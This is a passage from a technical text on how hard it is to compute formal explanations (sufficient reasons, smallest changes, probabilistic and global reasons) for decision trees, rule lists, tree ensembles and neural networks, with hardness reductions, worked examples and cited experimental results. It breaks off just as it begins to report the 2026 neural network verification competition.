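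Arenas and colleagues give a tree over three features on which deletion goes wrong at δ = 5/8. A version with ten features shows how far off the result can be. Let the class be 1 unless exactly nine of the ten features are 1. A tree with 111 nodes computes this function. For the instance with all ones, the probability of class 1 depends only on how many features are fixed:

| Features fixed | Probability of class 1 |
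|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.844 |
| 2 | 0.969 |
| 0 | 0.990 |

At δ = 0.99, deletion starts with all ten features and tries to drop one. The dropped feature is 0 half of the time, which leaves exactly nine ones, so the probability falls to 0.5. Deletion puts the feature back, fails in the same way with the other nine, and returns all ten. This set is not subset-minimal, because the empty set also meets the threshold, but a program can discover that only if it checks subsets of sets that fail the threshold.

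The hardness proof uses this problem. Arenas and colleagues first consider the simpler question of whether some of a tree's fixed features can be freed without lowering the probability of class 1. They show that this question is NP-hard and that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding subset-minimal probabilistic reasons would answer it. Even verifying that a proposed reason is subset-minimal is therefore hard.

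### Trees on which probabilistic reasons are easy

Two restrictions on the tree make the problem tractable. The first is monotonicity, which means that each value counts either for or against the decision. Arenas and colleagues prove that a subset-minimal probabilistic reason can be found in polynomial time for monotone trees. We can first open every feature whose value counts against the decision, which never lowers the probability. After that, opening a feature never raises the probability, so deletion works again. The result holds for any monotone family of models that supports fast counting, but only for subset-minimal reasons.

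The second restriction limits how many features can recur in different parts of the tree. For each node, some number of features occur both below it and elsewhere in the tree, and the largest such number is the tree's split number. The nine-node hollyhock tree has split number 0, because it tests each feature once. The eleven-node tree has split number 1, because it tests x1 on both sides of x2. If the split number stays below a fixed bound, both smallest and subset-minimal probabilistic reasons can be found in polynomial time.

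The method is simple when the split number is 0. For each node and each budget of fixed features, we compute the best probability of the instance's class that the subtree can reach. At a test, there are two options:

- Leave the feature open, divide the budget between the two branches in the best way, and take the mean of their values.
- Spend one unit of the budget on fixing the feature, and take the value of the instance's own branch with what remains.

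For (1,1,1,1), the results are:

| Node | Nothing fixed | At most one feature | At most two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| x4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| x3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x2 | 5/8 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 | 5/16 | 5/8 | 1 |

The bottom row gives the answer for every threshold. One feature is enough for any δ up to 5/8, and two are enough for certainty. The calculation works only if we can choose which features to fix in each branch separately. If both branches tested the same feature, fixing it in one would also fix it in the other. A program can try every way of fixing a few shared features, but the number of ways doubles with each additional one.

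For other trees, Arenas and colleagues translate the problem into a formula for SAT solvers and report that the solvers can handle practical instances. This translation is more complicated than the one for ordinary reasons because the formula must also encode the arithmetic of the probabilities.

### Why approximation fails too

For ordinary reasons, the greedy method finds one within a logarithmic factor of the smallest, but no comparable guarantee is likely for probabilistic reasons. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, assumes that satisfiability has no quasi-polynomial algorithm. He proves that, for any ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can then distinguish trees with n features where some set of at most n^ε features keeps the class with probability at least 1 − ε from those where no set of fewer than n − n^ε features keeps it with probability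 even ε.

With 10,000 features and ε = 1/4, ten features give 75% certainty in the first situation, while in the second no set of fewer than 9,990 features gives even 25%. The theorem describes how algorithms behave as trees grow, so it does not rule out success at this size, but it does rule out any useful general guarantee on the length of the result.

The gap is so large because of the last step of the proof. Kozachinskiy starts with a tree T for which it is hard to tell whether fixing some features to 1 makes class 1 almost certain or whether every such choice leaves it unlikely. He then adds a very large number of new features and builds a tree that outputs class 1 if T does or if all the new features are 1. The instance to explain has every feature set to 1. If some choice of features makes class 1 almost certain in T, that choice is a short reason. Otherwise, a reason must fix nearly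 all the new features, because each one left open halves the chance that they are all 1.

*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) describes this result as NP-hardness, but it needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. To make the gap in T wide enough, Kozachinskiy has to run a smaller tree many times on fresh copies of its features, which makes the combined tree quasi-polynomial in size. The new satisfiability algorithm of October 2026 does not refute the assumption, because it is far slower than quasi-polynomial.

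Arenas and colleagues report that Blanc and colleagues achieved a less demanding goal with efficient randomised algorithms. These algorithms find reasons that are short compared with the average size of such reasons for the model, though an individual applicant may still get a long one.

### Averaging over all instances

The difficulty largely disappears if we ask about the tree as a whole. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines a global version of probabilistic reasons. A set K of features is a global reason if an instance drawn at random and a second one drawn to agree with it on K have the same class with probability at least δ. This is the average, over all instances, of the probability used for local reasons.

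Bassan and colleagues prove that the global probability never falls when K grows, whatever the distribution of the features. To see why for a Boolean classifier, consider a group of instances with the same values on K, and let p be the fraction that are positive. Two random members of the group have the same class with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is a convex function of p. Adding a feature to K splits the group in two, and by convexity the average of this probability over the two parts is at least its value for the whole group. Adding a feature can lower the probability for one instance, but gains on other instances at least offset the loss.

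Deletion therefore works again if a program can compute the global probability. If the features are independent, it can do this by adding up, over all pairs of leaves with the same class, the probability that the first instance reaches one leaf and the second instance reaches the other. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a subset-minimal global reason for a tree takes polynomial time, while finding a local one is NP-hard.

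On the hollyhock tree with δ = 0.9, deletion proceeds as follows:

| Feature tried | Features still in K | Probability of the same class | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | x1, x2, x4 | 0.938 | x3 stays out |
| x4 | x1, x2 | 0.906 | x4 stays out |
| x2 | x1 | 0.766 | x2 goes back in |
| x1 | x2 | 0.641 | x1 goes back in |

Foliage and leaf shape thus determine the class of most plants. At δ = 1, K would have to contain every feature that can affect the class, which here means all four. Bassan and colleagues point out that this strict version often includes nearly all the features and explains little.

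A global reason can fail to explain an individual decision. Fixing {x1, x2} preserves the class with probability 0.906 on average over all plants, but with probability 1/4 for the hollyhock (1,0,1,1), because only one of the four plants that share its foliage and leaf shape is a hollyhock. An applicant who asks about a particular refusal still faces the hard problem, which an auditor can avoid by asking what generally drives the decisions.

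### The best global reason of a given size

Users may prefer to limit the number of features and ask for the most informative set within that limit. Koriche and Bounia cite psychological evidence that people can handle only about four or five interacting variables. Their algorithm finds a set of at most k features whose global probability is within ε of the best possible, and the user can make the chance of failure as small as desired. The algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable in k, 1/ε and the number of values per feature. It works for any classifier that can be run on arbitrary inputs, provided the features are independent.

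The algorithm relies on Fourier coefficients, which measure how strongly the class depends on each combination of features. For uniform Boolean features, we write both the class and the feature values as +1 and −1. The coefficient c(A) of a set A is the average, over all instances, of the class multiplied by the values of the features in A. The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, and the global probability of a set K is

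1/2 + 1/2 Σ c(A)²,

where the sum runs over all subsets A of K, including the empty set. For the hollyhock function, the squares are 100/256 for {x1}, 36/256 each for the empty set, {x2} and {x1, x2}, and 4/256 for each of the other twelve sets. For K = {x1, x2}, the sum is 208/256, which gives 0.906 as before.

In the formula, the probability cannot fall as K grows, because a larger K only adds squares. Adding features to K also never reduces the gain from adding another feature, and can increase it. Bassan and colleagues call this property supermodularity. For example, adding x2 to the empty set raises the probability by 0.07, but adding it to {x1} raises it by 0.14, because the interaction between the two features then also counts.

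Koriche and Bounia estimate the large coefficients without computing all 2^n of them. Their search takes one feature at a time and splits the combinations into groups by whether they include it. It drops a group when the estimated sum of the group's squared coefficients is small. Since all the squared coefficients add up to 1, only a few groups can remain at each stage. The program then uses the coefficients found to select the k features.

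A simpler, greedy method adds one feature at a time, always the one that raises the probability most. It can miss features that matter only together. If the class is 1 exactly when two features are equal, knowing either one alone leaves the probability at 1/2, while knowing both raises it to 1. In experiments on neural networks, Koriche and Bounia's algorithm found the best set more often than the greedy method, especially for larger k.

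## The same questions on rule lists, random forests and boosted trees

DNF formulas, decision lists, random forests and boosted trees, unlike single trees, support none of the nine original queries unless P = NP. To prove this, Audemard and colleagues first show that every query is hard for CNF formulas, which are sets of clauses that must all hold, each joining features and negated features by "or". They then show that decision lists, random forests and boosted trees can represent any CNF formula without being much larger. DNF formulas generally cannot, but they can represent the negation of a CNF formula at about the same size, which is enough for the proof because the queries cover both the positive and the negative class.

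### Satisfiability inside a query

Take the formula

(a or b) and (not a or c).

This one is easy to satisfy, for example with a = 0 and b = 1, but for large formulas of this kind the question is the satisfiability problem itself. Suppose we had a fast program that finds a subset-minimal sufficient reason for any classifier written as clauses. We could then test the formula like this:

1. Add a new feature d and one more clause, which requires at least one feature to be 0: (not a or not b or not c or not d).
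2. Ask the program to explain the decision on (1,1,1,1). This instance violates the new clause, so it is negative.
3. If the program returns the empty set, the formula is unsatisfiable. Otherwise it is satisfiable.

The empty set is a sufficient reason only if the classifier rejects every instance. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the classifier rejects every instance. If some assignment satisfies the formula, extending it with d = 0 also satisfies the new clause, so the classifier accepts the resulting instance.

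In the example, the program must return {a, b, d}. Changing any one of these three features to 0 makes the instance positive, so none can be dropped. The feature c can be left out, because c = 0 violates the second clause and c = 1 violates the new clause. If the original formula also contained the clauses "not b" and "not c", no assignment would satisfy it, and the program would return the empty set.

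The other queries need only small variations. In the table, F is the formula and d is the added feature.

| Classifier | Query | Answer exactly when F is unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| F holds and some feature is 0 | Sufficient reason for the all-ones instance | The empty set |
| F holds and some feature is 0 | Counterfactual of the all-ones instance | None exists |
| F holds or all features are 1 | Minimum-cardinality explanation of the all-ones instance | The instance itself |
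| F holds or all features are 1 | Is d = 1 mandatory in class 1? | Yes |
| F holds or all features are 1 | Distance from the all-ones instance to the farthest member of its class | 0 |
| F holds | Count the positive instances | 0 |
| F holds | List the positive instances | The list is empty |
| F holds and d = 1 | Is d irrelevant? | Yes |
| F holds and d = 0 | Can raising d take an instance out of class 1? | No |

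To write "F holds or all features are 1" as a set of clauses, we can make one copy of each clause of F for every feature and add that feature to the copy. With k clauses and n features, this gives kn clauses, so the classifier stays small.

### From clauses to votes

A tree for a clause tests its features in turn and returns 1 as soon as one of them satisfies the clause. The two clauses of the example become two small trees:

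```
a or b                     not a or c

a                          a
├─ 1: class 1              ├─ 0: class 1
└─ 0: b                    └─ 1: c
      ├─ 1: class 1              ├─ 1: class 1
      └─ 0: class 0              └─ 0: class 0
```

The third and last tree always votes 0. A majority is two of the three votes, so the forest returns 1 only when both clause trees vote 1. On (0,1,0) both vote 1, so the forest returns 1. On (1,1,0) the second clause is false, so the forest returns 0.

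For k clauses, we use k clause trees and k − 1 trees that always vote 0, as in the hardness proof for Shapley values, so the forest again outputs 1 only if every clause tree votes 1. We can turn this forest into a boosted model by giving every tree the same weight, or by replacing the constant trees with a single one that weighs k − 1 times as much as a clause tree.

Each tree in such a forest is trivial to analyse. The difficulty comes from the vote, because a program must find one instance that satisfies all the trees together.

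### Readable rules that are hard to query

Decision lists can express the same formulas. Each clause becomes a rule that rejects the instances violating it:

- if not a and not b, class 0;
- otherwise, if a and not c, class 0;
- otherwise, class 1.

Deciding whether a long list of this form ever returns class 1 is the satisfiability problem, even though most people would call this list interpretable and can follow it for any given instance.

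The DNF formula (not a and not b) or (a and not c) is true exactly when the original formula is false. Its negative instances are therefore the original's satisfying assignments, so any query about them is as hard as it was for the original formula.

The score of zero out of nine is strict, because a query counts as intractable if it is hard for either class. On DNF formulas, six of the nine queries are hard for only one class. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. For a refused applicant, a program can find a counterfactual by picking the rule with the fewest unmet conditions. It can also find a subset-minimal reason by dropping values one at a time as long as the rest still force a refusal. This is easy to check, since a set of values forces a refusal exactly when it violates at least one condition in every rule.

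Questions about an approved applicant are harder to answer. The nearest refused applicant must fail every rule. The rule that applied is a sufficient reason for approval, but it may contain unnecessary conditions. If the rules are "x1 and x2" and "x1 and not x2", then x1 alone guarantees approval, although neither rule shows this on its own. Finding such shorter reasons is hard when there are many rules. Counting, irrelevance and monotonicity are hard for both classes.

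Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason remains hard for a single decision list even if every rule has at most a constant number of conditions. Finding the smallest change is easier if the rules are short and few features need to change. If each rule has at most *a* conditions and the change involves at most *k* features, their algorithm takes time proportional to *a*^*k* times the square of the list's size. For *a* = 3 and *k* = 5, *a*^*k* is 243.

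The algorithm tries each rule of the other class as a target and changes the features that don't match it. If an earlier rule still applies, the algorithm breaks it, trying each of that rule's features in turn. The hollyhock list assigns class 1 if x1 and x2; otherwise class 0 if not x1; otherwise class 1 if x3 and x4; and otherwise class 0. For the plant (1,1,1,1), reaching the rule "not x1" takes one change, which also disables the first rule. Reaching the last rule takes two, because x2 has to change to break the first rule, and x3 or x4 has to change to break the third. The smallest change is therefore to x1 alone.

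### How much harder a vote makes each query

In their 2025 study of ensembles, Bassan and colleagues locate the queries more precisely. Their results cover both majority and weighted votes:

| Query | One tree | Ensemble of trees | Ensemble with a fixed number of trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set of features suffices | Polynomial | coNP-complete | Polynomial |
| Find the smallest change | Polynomial | NP-complete | Polynomial |
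| Find a minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-hard |
| Count the completions that keep the class | Polynomial | #P-complete | Polynomial |

Finding a minimum sufficient reason moves up a level in the polynomial hierarchy because a program that guesses a set of features can no longer check in polynomial time whether the set is sufficient. Bassan and colleagues closed a gap in an earlier proof of this result.

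Explaining a forest's decision is hard even when no tree has more than three tests. Satisfiability remains NP-complete when each clause has three features, and a tree for such a clause has only seven nodes. The added clause "some feature is 0" is long, but we can replace it with "d = 1" and explain an instance with d = 0. Bassan and colleagues prove that all the queries in the table are also hard for forests of such small trees.

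### Why a few trees are manageable

Reducing the number of trees helps, because a program can merge a few trees into one by attaching a copy of the next tree to each leaf of the tree built so far. Each path in the merged tree passes through one leaf of every original tree, and the majority vote of these leaves gives the class. For a boosted model, the program adds up the leaves' scores instead.

As Ordyniak and colleagues note, merging l trees with at most m leaves each gives a tree with at most m^l leaves. Merging three trees with 100 leaves each gives a tree with at most a million leaves, and a program can find a counterfactual on such a tree in milliseconds. For 100 such trees, the bound is 10^200. Removing repeated tests can make the merged tree much smaller, and over n yes/no features it never needs more than 2^n leaves. A forest over 20 yes/no features can therefore be merged into a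 tree with at most about a million leaves, however many trees the forest has.

A program can also avoid building the merged tree. A forest returns class 1 for some instance exactly when we can choose one positive leaf from each of a majority of its trees so that no two of their paths conflict. Checking pairs is enough because paths conflict only when one sets a feature to 0 and another sets it to 1. In the forest above, each clause tree has two positive leaves, and two of the four ways to combine them have no conflict. One combines the path (a = 1) with (a = 1, c = 1), and the other combines (a = 0, b = 1) with (a = 0). Each combination covers two of the eight instances, so the forest has four positive instances.

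This is a search for a clique in a graph whose vertices are the leaves, with an edge between two leaves of different trees if their paths are compatible. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that clique search can also be reduced to finding explanations, which makes finding explanations W[1]-hard or co-W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of trees. The exponent in the running time therefore probably has to grow with the number of trees, though the evidence for such statements has been weaker since October 2026. Finding a subset-minimal reason or a smallest change becomes fixed-parameter tractable if the trees also have a bounded number of leaves.

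Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are preferable to many shallow ones if a program has to explain them. Merging three trees with 100 leaves each into one tree gives at most 10^6 leaves, but for 100 trees with three leaves each the bound is about 5 × 10^47, although both ensembles have 300 leaves in total. With linear models, even an ensemble of two is hard to explain. If one model votes 1 when a weighted sum is at least t and the other votes 1 when the same sum is at most t, both vote 1 only when the sum is exactly t, and finding such an instance is the NP-complete subset-sum problem.

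### Explaining trained forests with a SAT solver

Typical forests have around 100 trees, far more than merging can handle in the worst case. In *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) tested how hard such forests are to explain in practice. They also prove that deciding whether a set of features is a subset-minimal sufficient reason is complete for the class Dᵖ. The problem combines a coNP question (does the set suffice?) with an NP question (does removing each feature on its own make it insufficient?).

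Their program keeps the deletion procedure for single trees but replaces restriction with a call to a SAT solver:

1. For every path of every tree, add the rule that the tree votes for the leaf's class if the conditions on the path hold.
2. Add the condition that another class wins the vote.
3. Fix the chosen features to their values in the instance and ask the solver for a solution. If there is none, the features suffice.

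For numeric features, the program collects all the thresholds in the forest and uses one variable for each interval between them.

The experiments ran on a laptop and used 32 public data sets and forests of 100 trees with depths from 3 to 8. Finding one reason took less than a second on average for 29 of the data sets. The table includes the three exceptions and two typical cases. Anchor is a widely used program that searches for sufficient feature values heuristically, so its explanations can also fit instances of another class.

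| Data set | Features | Classes | Nodes in the forest | Average time | Longest time | Anchor, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| karhunen | 64 | 10 | 6,198 | 2.78 s | 14.64 s | 28.15 s |
| letter | 16 | 26 | 44,304 | 1.61 s | 6.91 s | 2.48 s |
| vowel | 13 | 11 | 10,176 | 1.15 s | 4.52 s | 1.67 s |
| magic | 10 | 2 | 9,840 | 0.14 s | 2.13 s | 0.91 s |
| spambase | 57 | 2 | 4,614 | 0.11 s | 0.50 s | 6.18 s |

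The exact program was faster than Anchor on 96% of the instances. It was slowest on datasets with many classes, which did not have especially large forests. For example, the karhunen forest has fewer nodes than the magic forest but takes 20 times as long on average.

The worst-case results are therefore a poor guide to forests of this size. But the experiments don't show what happens with much deeper trees, and they used forests that classify by majority vote. The common library scikit-learn averages the trees' probability estimates instead, so Izza and Marques-Silva had to change its forests to match the theory.

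### Reasons that hold tree by tree

Explanations that meet a stricter condition than sufficiency can take less computation to find. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) studies majoritary reasons, which are sets of features that each force the class in more than half of the trees, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing this property. To check a set, a program fixes its features in each tree and counts the trees whose reachable leaves all have the right class. By trying to delete each feature in turn, the program finds a majoritary reason with at most one pass over the forest per feature, without a solver.

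A majoritary reason guarantees the decision, but it can contain features that are irrelevant to it. Consider a forest of three trees that return a, y and "not y". The second and third always cancel out, so the forest returns a. For a = 1 and y = 1, the only subset-minimal sufficient reason is {a}. But fixing a settles only one of the three trees, not a majority, so the majoritary reason is {a, y}. If a bank used such reasons to show that a protected feature is relevant, it could be wrong.

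Finding a smallest majoritary reason is still NP-hard, since a forest may consist of a single tree.

### Weighted votes

With boosted trees, a solver has to add up scores instead of counting votes. For example, a boosted model can represent the hollyhock concept with three trees: one returns x1 with weight 0.5, one returns x2 with weight 0.25, and one returns "x3 and x4" with weight 0.25. The class is 1 if the weighted sum exceeds 0.5. To check whether {x1, x2} suffices for the plant (1,1,1,1), we fix those two features and find the lowest sum that any values of the others can give. That sum is 0.75, which exceeds 0.5, so the two features are enough. With only x1 fixed, the lowest sum is exactly 0.5, so x1 alone is not enough.

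Early explainers for boosted trees encoded the sum as an arithmetic constraint, using integer programming or solvers that combine logic with arithmetic. Izza and Marques-Silva tried a similar encoding on forests, and it performed about as well as the earlier work on boosted trees. They gained their speed by replacing it with pure logic, which isn't directly possible with arbitrary weights. A later approach uses MaxSAT to find the completion that gives the other class the best total score. If even this completion leaves the decision unchanged, the features suffice.

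### Bounds on robustness

A robustness check also looks for the lowest score, but among all the inputs that a limited disturbance can reach. Adding up the lowest reachable leaf score from each tree quickly gives a lower bound. If this bound favours the decision, no disturbance within the limit can change the decision. Otherwise the check is inconclusive, because there may be no single input that reaches all these leaves.

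Suppose one tree returns 2 if a = 1 and −1 if a = 0, another returns −1 if a = 1 and 2 if a = 0, and the model approves when the sum is positive. The sum is always 1, so every applicant is approved, but adding the two trees' minima gives a lower bound of −2. Merging the trees before taking the minimum raises the bound to 1, which proves that the decision is robust. Merging 100 trees of eight leaves each in pairs gives 50 trees with at most 64 leaves each, so the tighter bound still takes little computation. Chen and colleagues, who gave the exact method for single trees, group trees this way for ensembles and can merge further to tighten the bound.

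*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* avoids the problem during training by keeping different trees' thresholds for the same feature far enough apart that a small change in that feature can affect at most one tree. A program can then analyse the trees separately and still get an exact answer.

### Compiling a forest once for many questions

A SAT solver starts again for each new instance. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, instead convert the whole forest into a form on which later queries are fast. They begin with a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any list. For votes of 0 and 1, the larger of two values is their "or" and the smaller is their "and", so sorting the votes gives a logical circuit. For three trees, the middle value is

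(T1 and T2) or (T3 and (T1 or T2)),

which is true exactly when at least two of them vote 1.

Building these circuits is easy. Even for 1,000 trees, the largest had 3.8 million nodes in total and took 324 seconds. But they do not make explanation queries tractable, just as writing down a formula does not reveal whether it is satisfiable. A second stage turns the circuits into decision graphs without contradictory paths, and this stage can be expensive. The following results are for trees of depth at most 4:

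| Data set | Trees | Nodes in the forest | Nodes per class after compilation | Time per class | Features to change, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| threeOf9 | 100 | 2,830 | 39 | 1.1 s | 1.16 |
| banknote | 100 | 1,996 | 1,783 | 14 s | 1.00 |
| ionosphere | 16 | 270 | 581,795 | 455 s | 1.73 |
| ann-thyroid | 100 | 2,092 | 293,176 | 2,228 s | 1.25 |
| wine-recog | 25 | 403 | 2,560,011 | 3,155 s | 1.41 |

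The number of trees in a forest is a poor predictor of the size of its compiled graph. The threeOf9 forest has 100 trees but only nine features, and together the trees compute a simple function. The wine forest is a seventh of the size, but its compiled graph is more than 60,000 times as large as the threeOf9 graph.

After compilation, a program can list all sufficient reasons for a decision and all the smallest changes that would reverse it. On most data sets this took well under a second per instance. The exceptions had very many reasons. Ionosphere averaged 761 per instance, and listing them took 77 seconds. Izza and Marques-Silva's program found a single reason for a 100-tree ionosphere forest in 0.03 seconds on average, so compilation is worthwhile only for users who need all the reasons or have many questions.

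The last column shows the average number of features that must change to reverse a decision. It was below two on all 19 data sets, which Ji and Darwiche describe as very low robustness. But this measure doesn't account for the size of each change. Moving one measurement from the bottom of its range to the top counts as a single change, even if no measurement error could cause it. The distances that Chen and colleagues use are better suited to questions about small disturbances.

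### Asking only about a table of data

Ensembles also become tractable if we ask about a fixed table of cases instead of all possible inputs. In their 2026 paper on global reasons, Bassan and colleagues prove that a program can then find a subset-minimal global reason in polynomial time for any model it can run, including forests and boosted trees. The program classifies every row once, groups the rows by their values on the chosen features, and computes the probability that two rows from the same group have the same class. Adding a feature never lowers this probability, so the program can find a subset-minimal reason by deleting features one at a time.

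For a single decision, the corresponding problem is still NP-hard, even on a table. The probability is just as easy to compute, but adding a feature can lower it, so deleting features can get stuck, as it can on a single tree.

The guarantee for global reasons covers only the rows in the table, and it can be trivial. If no two applicants have exactly the same income, each forms a group of one, and income alone determines the class with probability 1, even if the forest never tests income. Rounding incomes into a few bands makes the groups larger and the answer more informative, but the result then depends on the choice of bands.

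## The same questions on neural networks

Neural networks add up weighted inputs and compare the sum with a threshold, much as boosted trees add up weighted votes. The hardness proof for ensembles therefore carries over with few changes, and none of the nine original queries can be answered in polynomial time on networks either, unless P = NP.

### One unit per clause

A threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. Audemard and colleagues build one such unit for each clause of a formula. A feature that appears in the clause without negation gets weight 1, a negated feature gets −1, and all others get 0. The bias is the number of negated features minus 1. The total then equals the number of satisfied conditions in the clause minus 1, so the unit outputs 0 only if the instance violates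 the clause.

A final unit gives every clause unit weight 1. With k clauses its bias is −k, so it outputs 1 only if all the clause units do. For the formula (a or b) and (not a or c) from the previous section, this gives:

| Unit | Total | Outputs 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| u | a + b − 1 | a or b |
| v | −a + c | not a or c |
| Output | u + v − 2 | both clauses hold |

The network has three layers, counting the inputs. It returns class 1 for some instance exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and the additions that reduced satisfiability to each of the nine queries work here too. The hollyhock concept needs three clause units, one each for x1, "x2 or x3" and "x2 or x4".

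Most modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs) instead, which output relu(z) = max(0, z). When the inputs are 0 or 1, these units can also act as logic gates:

- "not x" is relu(1 − x);
- "x and y" is relu(x + y − 1);
- "x or y" is relu(1 − relu(1 − x − y)).

Barceló and colleagues use these gates to turn any Boolean circuit into a ReLU network in polynomial time. If a value has to skip a layer, they pass it through a unit that computes relu(x), which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. For a formula made of clauses, one hidden layer is enough, with one unit per clause. For example, the unit relu(1 − x2 − x3) outputs 1 if a plant violates "x2 or x3" and 0 otherwise. The output unit then only has to check that every clause's unit outputs 0.

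The weights in a binarized network are all −1 or 1, so a unit can't ignore a feature by giving it weight 0. Audemard and colleagues get around this by feeding in every feature twice. If a clause doesn't contain a feature, its unit gives the two copies opposite weights, so their contributions cancel out. This works only if the two copies always agree. For example, the network for the unsatisfiable formula "a and not a" returns class 1 when the copies of a differ. The construction therefore proves hardness for binarized networks with a fixed first step that duplicates the features, but not for those whose inputs can vary freely.

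### Perceptrons against trees

A perceptron is a single threshold unit. It can't represent every Boolean function, but it can represent the hollyhock concept, by returning class 1 when

3x1 + 2x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 5.

For the plant (1,1,1,1) the sum is 7. To find the smallest change, Barceló and colleagues change features in order of how much each change lowers the sum, largest first, until the class changes. Changing x1 lowers the sum to 4, so one change is enough.

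The same order gives a minimum sufficient reason. We fix the features one by one, starting with the most important, and set the others to their worst values. With only x1 fixed, the sum can fall to 3, but with x1 and x2 fixed it can't fall below 5, so {x1, x2} is a smallest reason. This works because each feature contributes the same amount to a weighted sum whatever the others are. The problem is NP-hard on a tree because how much a feature helps there depends on which others are already fixed.

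Counting is harder for perceptrons than for trees. A program can go through the features and record how many settings produce each sum. For the hollyhock perceptron, the sums from 0 to 7 come from 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 settings, so 5 instances have a sum of 5 or more and are positive. As with compiling a threshold unit into a decision diagram, this is quick if the weights are small whole numbers, but in general the problem is #P-complete. Barceló and colleagues note that a polynomial-time algorithm can still approximate the count to within any chosen relative error without using randomness.

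### Adding hidden layers

Hidden layers make all four of the queries that Barceló and colleagues studied hard:

| Query | Tree | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Check whether a set of features suffices | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find a minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
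| Count the positive completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The proof for the smallest change starts from the vertex covers of a graph. It takes one feature per vertex and one clause per edge, which requires at least one end of the edge to be 1. For a triangle with vertices a, b and c, the formula is

(a or b) and (b or c) and (a or c).

The all-zeros instance is negative, and changing it to a positive one means choosing a vertex cover. The smallest change therefore has the size of the smallest vertex cover, which is two here. Finding a smallest vertex cover is NP-hard, so finding a smallest change is too.

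Counting positive instances is #P-complete for both perceptrons and ReLU networks, but networks are harder in two ways. Counting stays hard even when their weights are small integers, and under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can approximate the count to within a given relative error. Such an algorithm could distinguish zero positive instances from one or more, and so could determine whether a formula encoded as a network is satisfiable.

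Finding a smallest probabilistic sufficient reason is harder still. In their 2026 paper on global reasons, Bassan and colleagues write that earlier work proved this problem NP^PP-hard for formulas made of clauses, and that the result extends to neural networks. NP^PP contains the problems that would be in NP if an algorithm could also compare numbers of satisfying assignments in a single step.

Over a fixed table of data, global reasons are as easy to find for networks as for forests. Bassan and colleagues also prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a global reason whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. For single decisions, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a reason within any bounded factor of the smallest, under standard assumptions.

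### Shallow and deep networks

All the table's hardness results for ReLU networks already hold for a small, fixed number of layers, and adding more layers doesn't move the queries into a higher class. The table therefore doesn't show deep networks to be harder to explain than shallow ones.

Barceló and colleagues find a difference by treating the number of features that may change as a parameter. They analyze the smallest-change query using the W(Maj) hierarchy, a sequence of classes whose level t corresponds to circuits of depth t. These circuits consist only of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 and so resemble threshold units.

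For networks with 3t + 3 layers, not counting the inputs, the query is hard for level t and belongs to level 3t + 7. The query therefore belongs to level 10 on six-layer networks (t = 1) and is hard for level 11 on 36-layer networks (t = 11). If level 11 contains problems that level 10 does not, the query is strictly harder on the deeper networks.

The result assumes that the levels of the hierarchy differ, which nobody has proved. The theorem also limits the number of digits in the weights, and it doesn't separate six layers from 20. Even on six-layer networks, the query is hard for the lowest level of the hierarchy, which Fellows and colleagues had shown to be the same class as W[1].

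### How exact verifiers work

Verifiers are programs that try to prove a property of a network for all inputs in some region, or find an input that violates it. They can check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason by fixing those features, letting the others vary, and looking for an input that the network classifies differently.

Once we know which ReLUs receive a positive input and which a negative one, the score of a ReLU network is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Linear programming can then find its minimum quickly. The trouble is that 300 ReLUs can have up to 2^300 combinations of signs. Verifiers rule out most of them in bulk:

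1. Compute a range for the input of each ReLU. If the range contains no negative numbers, the ReLU passes its input on unchanged, and if it contains no positive numbers, the ReLU outputs 0.
2. For every other ReLU, draw one straight line above its graph and one below it. Combine these lines into a lower bound on the network's score for the original class.
3. If the bound shows that the class can't change, stop. Otherwise split one of the undecided ReLUs into a positive and a negative case and repeat the procedure for each.

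Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and returns class 1 if the score

0.2 + relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 0.5)

is at least 0. The true minimum is 0.2, so the class is always 1. The first ReLU ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.5. If we treat these ranges as unrelated, the score could be as low as −0.8.

Bounding each ReLU with a straight line works better because both bounds depend on the same x. On this interval, relu(x) is at least x/2 and relu(x − 0.5) is at most (x + 1)/4, so the score is at least −0.3. This bound is still too weak for a proof, so we split the first ReLU into two cases. If x is negative, both ReLUs output 0 and the score is 0.2. If x is positive, relu(x) equals x and relu(x − 0.5) is at most x/2, so the score is again at least 0.2. This completes the proof without splitting the second ReLU.

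In the worst case, a verifier has to split nearly every ReLU, as the hardness results suggest. Its performance in practice depends on the quality of the bounds. The verifier α,β-CROWN improves them by adjusting the slopes of the lower lines to get the best bound and by including the conditions from earlier splits. It also handles many cases at once on a graphics processor.

### The 2026 verification competition

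Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compare 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems with an average time limit of about two and a half minutes. Some results were:

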